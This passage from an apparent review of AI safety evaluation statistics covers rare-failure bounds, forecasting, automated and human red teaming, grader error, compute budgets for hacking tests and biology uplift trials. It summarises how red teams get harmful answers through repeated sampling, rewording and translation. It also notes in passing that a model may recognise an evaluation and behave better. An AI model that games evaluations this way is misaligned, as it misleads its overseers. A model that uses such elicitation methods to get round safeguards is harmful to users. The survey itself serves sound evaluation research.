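For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 25 clean answers, the bound is 12% (the exact figure is 11%), so a model that fails one time in nine could still pass a 25-question test without a failure. For 520 clean prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, the bound is 3/520, or 0.58%.

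A failure rate of 0.58% would mean about 5,800 failures in a million conversations if every conversation resembled the benchmark's prompts, but 0.58 failures if only one conversation in 10,000 did, as in the earlier example.

Under the same rule, reducing the bound from 0.58% to 0.001%, or one in 100,000, would take 300,000 clean trials, and that bound would apply to only one kind of request.

### How much a clean result should change one's mind

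An upper bound describes what remains possible, but a developer also wants to know how strongly the result favours one conclusion over another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this with a likelihood ratio. The calculation compares two hypotheses, an elevated failure rate and an acceptable one, which in most of the examples is half as high. If the elevated rate is 1% and the acceptable rate 0.5%, the likelihood ratio for n clean prompts is

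(0.99 / 0.995)ⁿ.

Multiplying the prior odds that the model has the elevated rate by this ratio gives the updated odds. For 520 prompts the ratio is 0.073, which would lower a 50% probability of the elevated rate to about 7%. If the two rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio would be 0.77 and the probability would fall only to 44%, so the same clean result would provide almost no evidence about a failure that rare.

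Kaur's formula gives the number of clean prompts needed for each purpose:

| Purpose of the clean result | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shift the odds towards safety by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Give a model with the elevated rate less than a 5% chance of a clean result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Shift the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
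| Shift the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The second row uses a different standard from the others. It is based only on how often a bad model would pass by luck, with no comparison to an acceptable rate. The last row would suit a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay.

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result shifts the odds by less than a factor of two if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 72,000. Kaur argues that for failures rarer than that, developers should stop enlarging benchmarks and rely on other evidence. This threshold depends on the chosen budget and on defining "acceptable" as half the elevated rate. If an acceptable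 model never failed, the threshold would be one in 144,000. A company could also afford to run more than 100,000 automated prompts, but writing that many substantially different prompts is harder than running them.

Comparing two models takes more prompts than judging one. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% in the new model. None of the eight test suites in the paper contains that many.

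Kaur also finds that when the elevated rate is 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a run with one harmful answer. Both results favour the acceptable rate, because a model should fail about five of the 520 prompts at the elevated rate and two or three at the acceptable rate. When the elevated rate is 0.1%, one failure raises the odds of the elevated rate by a factor of 1.54, while a clean run lowers them by a factor of 1.3.

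### Why a discriminating test can beat a larger one

The same calculation applies when each trial is a whole red-teaming campaign instead of a single prompt. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign gets harmful output from a dangerous model, and q₀ the chance for an acceptable one. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is acceptable are multiplied by (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁). In Kaur's invented example, q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, so one unsuccessful campaign multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to do the same if a dangerous model failed on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%.

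A high q₁, like the sensitivity of a quick test, means little on its own. Suppose the red team breaks 90% of dangerous models but also 85% of acceptable ones. An unsuccessful campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by only 0.15/0.10 = 1.5. Five such campaigns together multiply the odds by 7.6, which is less than the effect of one campaign of the better kind.

Campaigns can still be slower, since one expert campaign may take several weeks and 4,400 automated prompts an afternoon. The argument matters most for failures so rare that no practical number of prompts would be enough. It also requires an estimate of q₁, which evaluators get by trying the procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the success rate. If the model under test recognises the evaluation and behaves better,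 q₁ will be lower for that model than for the reference model, and the formula will overstate the strength of the evidence from a clean result.

### The independence assumption

These figures hold only if the trials are approximately independent. Kaur warns that a hundred prompts from one expert, each building on the last answer, count as a single trial. Fixed benchmarks have a milder version of the problem because they often contain many prompts written from one template. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as about 153 independent ones, and the rule of three would give a bound of roughly 2% instead of 0.58%.

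Counting several answers to one prompt creates the same difficulty. In Kaur's example from the 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic tested 328 prompts, sampled five answers to each, and reported four prompts with at least one answer worse than a fixed refusal. A reader can estimate the failure rate per prompt (the 95% interval is 0.33% to 3.09%) but not the rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience, because the card doesn't give the number of bad answers.

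A larger sample does not help if the prompts are unlike those in real use. Kaur found that, by one measure of wording, prompts in two leading benchmarks were about three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. Most of those queries were ordinary, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

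A model that refuses a prompt once may still comply on a later attempt, so checking one answer per prompt can understate the risk and hide differences between models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers looked only at the most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

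In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how a model will behave on many more prompts than they tested. They estimate each tested prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance, often small, that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so they take the top ten and extrapolate how the maximum will grow as prompts are added.

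The extrapolation relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under certain conditions, −log(−log p) rises linearly with log n, where p is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by 0.75, from −4 to −3. If the relationship stays linear, each further tenfold increase does the same, giving exponents of −2.25 at 10,000 prompts and about −1.69 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts should then produce the behaviour about 2% of the time, 20 times the highest rate in the original sample.

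To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models and their base versions, they used 100, 500 or 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Sampling enough answers to check the forecasts would have taken a great deal of computation, so in most experiments they calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence directly from the model's output probabilities.

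When forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000, the method came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings it did so 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they would falsely reassure a developer.

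A smaller experiment counted how many sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku contained a key piece of information. The average error was much smaller, at 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. Another experiment varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a model, and measured how often the model chose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05 in probability. It rose to 0.14 when no system prompt in the sample had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

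The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the sample contained. A popular model may handle billions of queries, so a forecast from 1,000 prompts would have to cover a million times as many, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. The test prompts came from the same source as the sample, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour, as attackers do once they learn what works.

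### Later methods for estimating rare failures

Jones and colleagues had to use a fixed sentence because sampling took too much computation, and Angell and colleagues have since reduced the amount required. They alter the internal activity of a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the difference. If the copy produces a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. This technique, importance sampling, matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the tests covered only small models without extended reasoning.

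With this more efficient method, the researchers could measure how much the wording of a request affects the chance of a harmful answer. They had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to get around the safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be badly wrong for another wording of the same request.

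They also used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so both parts must have contained versions of many of the same requests. Predicting the worst case for entirely new requests would be harder.

Other methods look for the region where failures are concentrated. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes around ten million runs with plain sampling. On simple mathematics problems with varying names and numbers, they found that a few values caused most of the errors. On one problem, 82% of one model's errors occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. By sampling such cases more often and correcting for the oversampling, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs. It is unclear whether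 harmful answers cluster as neatly, because safety tests rarely have such a well-defined list of variables.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses even rarer outputs, with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It proposes a way of scoring estimates that can penalise errors in one direction more heavily, which would suit safety work because an underestimate there usually does more harm than an overestimate.

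Importance sampling of the kind Angell and colleagues use isn't possible for an outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a model. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, offer an alternative that reaches a rare event in stages. Their target was excessively long output, which wastes computing power. They sent 1,000 randomly generated prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and kept the 10% with the longest responses. They then made variations on those prompts that still produced long responses, kept the longest 10% again, and repeated the step once more. At the last stage 33.5% of responses reached 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which gives an estimate of

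0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335,

or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 runs, in which plain sampling would have turned up about one such response. For GPT-5.4 the estimate was 1.3%.

In four setups where Eshra and colleagues could compare the method with plain sampling, the average estimates agreed. They do not claim accuracy for much rarer events. Changing only the small model that supplied the random prompts changed the estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as failure rates in real use. Estimating those rates would require prompts like the ones users send, such as replayed conversations.

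## Fixed prompts, automated attackers and human red teams

The calculations in the last section were for a given set of prompts. When developers test a model's safeguards, the prompts may come from a fixed list, a program that searches for failures, or people who adapt to the model's responses. When someone has already defined the failure to look for, programs usually find more failures than one person or a small team does. Large groups of people still find failures that programs miss, and people decide what counts as a failure.

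### What each method can find

A fixed list of harmful requests measures how often a model gives answers that a grader, usually another AI model, marks as harmful. The list cannot reveal a failure that none of its requests triggers, and old lists become too easy. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou et al., 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on four older public lists and got harmful answers to 0–8% of the requests. New requests written by a program succeeded 29–84% of the time. The paper labels the old lists "human red teaming", but nobody adapted them to the models' answers. The researchers also kept only the new requests expected to work on at least five of six smaller models. The gap therefore shows how weak old lists are, but provides little evidence about how well human red teamers perform.

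An automated search starts with a description of the unwanted behaviour and revises its prompts according to how the answers score, until it succeeds or reaches its query limit. Testers count the goals it achieved or the distinct failures it found. It can try thousands of variations, but it misses any failure that its scoring doesn't detect, and it may find harmless answers that the grader wrongly marks as harmful.

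A human red team works from a brief, and the result is either the number of failures the team finds or the number of scenarios in which someone succeeds. People can notice a problem that nobody listed, but their skill varies and their work is hard to repeat on the next model. They can also miss harms that affect people unlike themselves. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study with 15 red teamers, found that few of them used research on real users to decide which harms to look for.

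### Comparisons on the same systems

The largest comparison comes from Crucible, a public platform where users try to make guarded chatbots break a rule, for example by revealing a secret. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days. Users solved 69.5% of challenges when they automated at least some of their work, and 47.6% when they worked only by hand. The platform checks solutions exactly, so errors by AI graders did not affect these rates.

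Automation itself may not explain the difference, because users chose their own methods and those who wrote programs may have been more skilled or persistent. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual sessions. In over half of the 347 automated cases, the user had also worked on the challenge by hand.

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, counts the Crucible study among those showing that automated attackers find more, faster and at lower cost. But Mulla and colleagues compared success and time, and people were faster, with a median solution time of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. This is partly because users had no reason to automate a challenge they could solve in a minute or two.

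People did better than an automated search in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The study compared the two on 29 scenarios, using a prize competition with more than 500 participants. At least one person succeeded in every scenario. The search, with up to 800 queries per scenario, succeeded in 69%, and a fixed attack succeeded in none. But many people tried each scenario, while the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

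Defences that pass fixed tests have often failed against adaptive testers. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences, most with attack success rates above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of them.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared people and programs given the same number of queries to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Three experts found 12 distinct failures, fixed templates found 18, an existing automated tool found 23, and the researchers' own tool found 47. The researchers counted failures in the six categories their tool was built to search, which favoured it, and three experts are a small sample. Still, the existing tool also found almost twice as many failures as the experts.

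None of these studies included ordinary use. A pilot by the US standards agency NIST did, and Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organisations submitted seven applications for it. The agency tested them with fixed prompts, with human red teams, and with people using them normally. NIST (2025) gives example risk scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. These are the scores based on annotators' reading of the conversations:

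| Application | Fixed prompts | Human red team | Ordinary use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 3.52 | 3.06 |
| TV guide that should avoid spoilers | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 |

The red team's score was close to the score from ordinary use for all three applications. The fixed prompts gave much lower scores for two applications and a much higher one for the third. Each application had only three to eight fixed prompts, so a few bad answers could change the score a lot. Three low-stakes applications are too few to show that red teaming generally predicts ordinary use, but they do show that a short fixed list can give scores that are too low or too high.

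### Why success rates often cannot be compared

Most of these studies report an attack success rate, which is usually the share of harmful goals the tester achieved. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such rates often cannot show which model is safer or which attack is stronger, because teams measure different things under the same name.

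The number of attempts makes the largest difference. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer each time it receives any of 100 requests, and a request counts as a success if any attempt works. The expected success rate is then:

| Attempts per request | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 392 | 98% |

The last row matches a published study that reported success rates of 89% for its new method and 31% for an older one. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the older method had one. The Crucible data show the same effect: 2% of single attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried.

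Testing models with different numbers of attempts can reverse their ranking. A team that tries each request once on a model with a 2% failure rate will report failures on about 2% of requests. A team that tries each request 50 times on a model with a 0.5% failure rate will report at least one failure on about 22% of requests, although that model fails a quarter as often per attempt.

The number of attempts is not enough to convert one rate into the other. Two models might each give harmful answers to 20% of requests on a single attempt. The first might always fail on the same fifth of the requests and never on the others, so its rate would stay at 20% however often the testers tried. The second might have a 20% chance of failing on each attempt at any request, so its rate would reach 89% after ten attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they varied the randomness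 of two Llama 2 models' answers. The single-attempt rate stayed near 20% at most settings, while the rate over 49 attempts rose with the randomness. To compare two such results, a reader needs the outcomes for each request.

Simply repeating a request can also appear to work nearly as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods had reported an 88% success rate for the best method on that model. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a new method should at least beat simple repetition.

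Those 160 requests were meant to break AI companies' usage policies. The researchers checked the ten about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that complying would clearly break it in one case, was borderline in seven and was clearly acceptable in two. A high success rate on such requests is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

### Errors by the models that grade answers

Two teams could use the same requests, number of attempts and grader and still get misleading results. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each produce harmful answers half the time, with a grader that correctly judges 80% of each system's answers. Yet the first system scores 46% and the second 60%.

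This can happen if the grader makes different kinds of error on each system. Suppose half of each system's answers are harmful, and the grader catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones. The measured rate is 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.46. If the figures for the second system are 90% and 30%, the measured rate is 0.60. A single accuracy figure therefore doesn't show whether a grader's errors affect two systems equally. Testers need to check the grader against human judgments separately for each system and each attack method.

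Graders can also be much less accurate on adversarial tests than on the data used to validate them. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers collected human ratings of 6,642 answers from four open models. An AI grader had flagged all of the answers as harmful, but the human raters judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful. The researchers then tested four other graders on a subset that was half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On answers to unmodified requests, one common grader's accuracy ranged from 45% to 58%, depending on which model had answered. Combining the graders did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them were wrong.

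The sample makes graders look worse than they would on a complete test, because it left out every answer the first grader had passed. Most of those were plain refusals, which are easy to judge. But the reported success rate comes from the flagged answers, so poor accuracy on them matters.

Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer but the grader wrongly flags 1% of its answers. After 100 attempts per request, the reported success rate would be 63%, the same as for the model in the table that really fails 1% of the time. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate against one model had the lowest after the researchers corrected for wrongly flagged answers. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

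Having people check the successes is more reliable, as Nasr and colleagues did for all of theirs, but human judgment also has limits. In the NIST pilot, before calibrating their judgments, annotators answered "unable to determine" in 111 of the 741 cases where they had to decide whether an application had broken its rules.

### How instructions shape the findings

Automated and human red teams both need instructions on what to look for before they begin. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and found that instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some defined harm in detail, and others did not define it.

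They then tested how much this matters. They took the instructions from five real human exercises and rewrote each for three areas of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) and three levels of detail. An AI attacker used each of the 45 versions to produce 100 attacks on each of five open models, 22,500 in all. An AI grader scored the 20,812 usable results.

| Instructions | Success rate |
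| --- | --- |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Broad / intermediate / specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

The effect of naming a specific harm depended on the harm and the model. For physical harm, the broadest instructions succeeded 13.9% of the time against one well-guarded model, and the most specific ones 5.3%. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe harm triggers refusals. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best on average. In their statistical model, a typical change in the area of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, close to the 1.31 for a typical change of target model. Two teams may therefore get different results because of their instructions, not the models they tested.

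The evidence is stronger for the effects of the area and specificity of harm, which the researchers varied deliberately, than for those of examples and definitions. Examples and definitions came with the original five sets of instructions, so other differences between those sets may explain their apparent effects. The experiment also had no human testers, who may react differently to the same wording. The main patterns reappeared when a leading commercial model replaced the small open model as the attacker, and success rates were higher overall.

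Gaikwad argues that a benchmark includes only the harms, languages and settings that its creators thought of, and that an automated attacker searches within those limits. Better results therefore show that the search is more efficient, not that the list of harms is complete. Gaikwad compares this with cryptography before the 1990s. Specialists tested the mathematics of their systems, but a 1993 survey of cash machine fraud found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation and human procedures.

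To test the idea, Gaikwad sent 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. An AI grader marked 35 of the 375 non-English answers (9.3%) as unsafe, and none of the 75 English ones. No native speaker checked the translations or the grades, and some of the 35 may be grading errors. The 375 requests were the same 75 in five languages, so they provide less evidence than 375 independent requests would.

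The experiment supports the claim that an English list can miss failures in other languages. It is weaker evidence that people must do the testing, because after Gaikwad chose the languages, the rest was automatic and took about two hours on a laptop. A current AI model could also suggest languages or harms to add. Gaikwad accepts that the argument would fail if an automated attacker limited to an English-centred list found locally specific harms as often as local people do, but the experiment does not test this.

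### When automated search can replace people

Automated search can replace most manual work when testers have already defined the failure, can check reliably whether it occurred, and need to repeat the test on many versions of a model. If a person finds a new kind of failure, for example, a program can try thousands of variations on it and repeat them after each round of training. Mulla and colleagues recommend this division of labour. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) likewise argues that much of what companies call red teaming could be structured and automated, while the rest requires people who can devise realistic scenarios. In 2025, however, 11 of the 15 red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them.

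Developers still need people to judge answers that automated graders score unreliably. They also need people to decide which harms and settings to test, at least until someone shows that programs can do this equally well. And before claiming that safeguards will hold against determined users, a developer needs people to test them. The automated search failed in about nine of the 29 shared scenarios, and people succeeded in all of those. Automated attackers have improved since 2025, so the gap may now be smaller, but a developer would have to repeat the comparison to know.

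A developer can therefore start fixing a problem once an automated search finds a harmful answer and a person confirms it, without waiting for a red team. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only to the extent that the same search succeeds against models known to be unsafe and fails against safe ones, as Kaur's calculation showed.

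## Short tests of dangerous capabilities

Capability tests measure what a model could do for someone who had already got past its safeguards. Quick tests sometimes underestimate this and sometimes overestimate it. A hacking test with a small computing budget can miss an ability that the model would show if it worked for longer. A biology quiz can suggest that the model gives its users practical help when it doesn't. A developer who misses an ability may release a dangerous model with weak safeguards, while one who overestimates it may impose unnecessary delays and restrictions.

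### Computing budgets

At each step of a hacking task, an AI agent runs a command, reads the result and decides what to try next. Every step uses tokens, and evaluators usually stop the attempt after a fixed number of tokens or steps to limit the cost and keep results comparable. Until late 2025 the limit rarely affected the score, because most models got stuck early when they lost track of what they had tried or could not recover from a mistake.

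This changed with the models of November 2025, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI and the security company Irregular each tested older and newer models on some of their private hacking tasks, with unusually large budgets of up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 steps at Irregular. AISI also gave the models a tool that condensed the record of earlier steps, so that a long attempt still fitted into the text a model can take in at once. All the models did better with more tokens, and the newer ones gained most. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens produced the first solutions to about 8% of AISI's tasks.

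Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds roughly 5.4 points. If the trend continued, the model would solve about 35% with 100 million tokens and would need some 650 million to reach 50%. A developer with an indicative threshold of 20% would clear this model after the short test with 2 million tokens but not after the long one with 50 million.

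Long attempts are not very expensive. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and never more than $60. At that average, a hundred tasks with ten attempts each would cost around $10,000, much less than a human trial. However, the evidence covers only hacking, and AISI ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely.

AISI's later study *More compute, more capability* extended the work to other fields. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software engineering benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, performance rose by about 22% with up to 5 million tokens. On HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. According to AISI, extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example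 by running its code or trying out an attack. If so, hacking tests need the largest budgets, and a short test of medical advice may work as well as a long one.

A fixed limit also affects the hardest tasks most. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI found that an agent needs about five to ten times as many tokens for a task that would take a skilled person ten times as long (a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0). One simulated attack on a computer network would take an expert around 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. When a model fails such a task under a small limit, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacked the ability or ran out of tokens.

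Newer models make better use of a large budget, so testing with a fixed limit tends to underestimate the newest model most, and that is usually the one awaiting release. AISI now tests models at several budgets and checks whether the score is still rising at the largest one. It is also trying to forecast high-budget results from lower-budget attempts. Such forecasts would be very useful to a developer with little time, but AISI still considers forecasting these results an open question.

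### Repeated attempts and better tools

An attacker can also spend a budget on many separate attempts. If a model solves a task 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

A short test could easily miss a dangerous capability if the model succeeds in only 5% of attempts. METR normally runs each task six times, and the chance that all six attempts fail is 0.95⁶, or 74%. The model would then score zero on a task that an attacker with 50 attempts would probably complete. At $10 per attempt, a success would cost $200 on average.

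The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are only partly so. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, a 2025 model, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would clearly help with the mixed group. They might also help with some of the apparent failures, because a handful of attempts cannot distinguish a 5% chance of success from no chance.

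The attacker must also be able to recognise a success. A hacker knows at once whether an attempt has worked, but someone following a laboratory procedure may need weeks to find out, which makes trying 50 versions hardly practical. One success in 50 attempts is therefore more worrying in a hacking test than in a biology test.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is very small, because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker gets the most for their money at the budget where the cost per success is lowest. But testing at that budget does not show the limit of the model's ability, and a well-funded attacker may be willing to pay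 more for each success.

The software around the model also matters, although its effect is harder to isolate. When METR (2026) moved from its own testing system, Vivaria, to the AI Security Institute's Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. The table shows each model's time horizon, which is the human working time needed for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
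| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher scores in Vivaria, and METR concluded that both were somewhat sensitive to the tools and prompts. On a larger set of tasks, the difference almost disappeared, with o3 at 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. Switching between two reasonable general-purpose systems therefore changed the results only a little. But METR did not try to find the best tools for each model, so the comparison does not show how much an attacker could gain from weeks of careful adjustment.

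For its regular tests, METR first tries each model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose suitable tools and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model on the main set. Keeping the two sets separate prevents the evaluators from tailoring the tools to the main tasks.

### Biology questions and laboratory work

Question benchmarks in biology tend to overstate how dangerous a model is. They test whether it knows facts, can plan an experiment and can find errors in a procedure. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that leading models already outperform experts on such benchmarks. Their eight-week trial, run by the research group Active Site, tested whether this knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work.

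Of the 153 participants, 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The organisers chose the models for their high scores on biology benchmarks and had the developers' safety classifiers switched off. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome the researchers had registered in advance. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times that of the internet-only group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

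That interval is too wide to show that the models didn't help. It is compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. On one of those four, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of those steps were completed by more people in the AI group than in the internet group. Using a statistical model that combined the tasks, they estimated that AI increased success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the registered outcome.

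The high benchmark scores did not carry over, likely for several reasons. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. On one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. The AI group sent in their first orders sooner than the internet group but got them right about as often. Much of the work also depends on manual skill and recognizing a good result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

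The most serious objection to the trial is that it was too small for such a difficult task. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The internet group had five successes, so the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to be statistically significant.

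The models were also old by current standards. Participants started with OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, among others, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the end. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer models designed for biology make fewer errors.

More skilled users might have got more out of the same models. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. On the one task with enough successes to check, people who used the models more did no better, but people who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit. The trial was also easier than a real attempt, because it provided the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, so even a large benefit would not have shown that a beginner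 could complete a whole project alone.

A second study of beginners, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), appeared in the same month and used only computer-based tasks. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding tasks, usually one each. This design can show whether beginners get correct answers from a model, which is closer to real use than testing the model alone. It doesn't cover manual work, which many participants in the laboratory trial had trouble with.

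Trials may be faster when people can do the whole task on a computer. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make an AI training program run faster. They were randomly assigned to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone used AI, the pilot measured the difference between the two models, not the benefit over working without AI. But every participant produced a running time that could be compared with the others, whereas 144 of the 153 people in the laboratory trial were counted only as failures on the main outcome.

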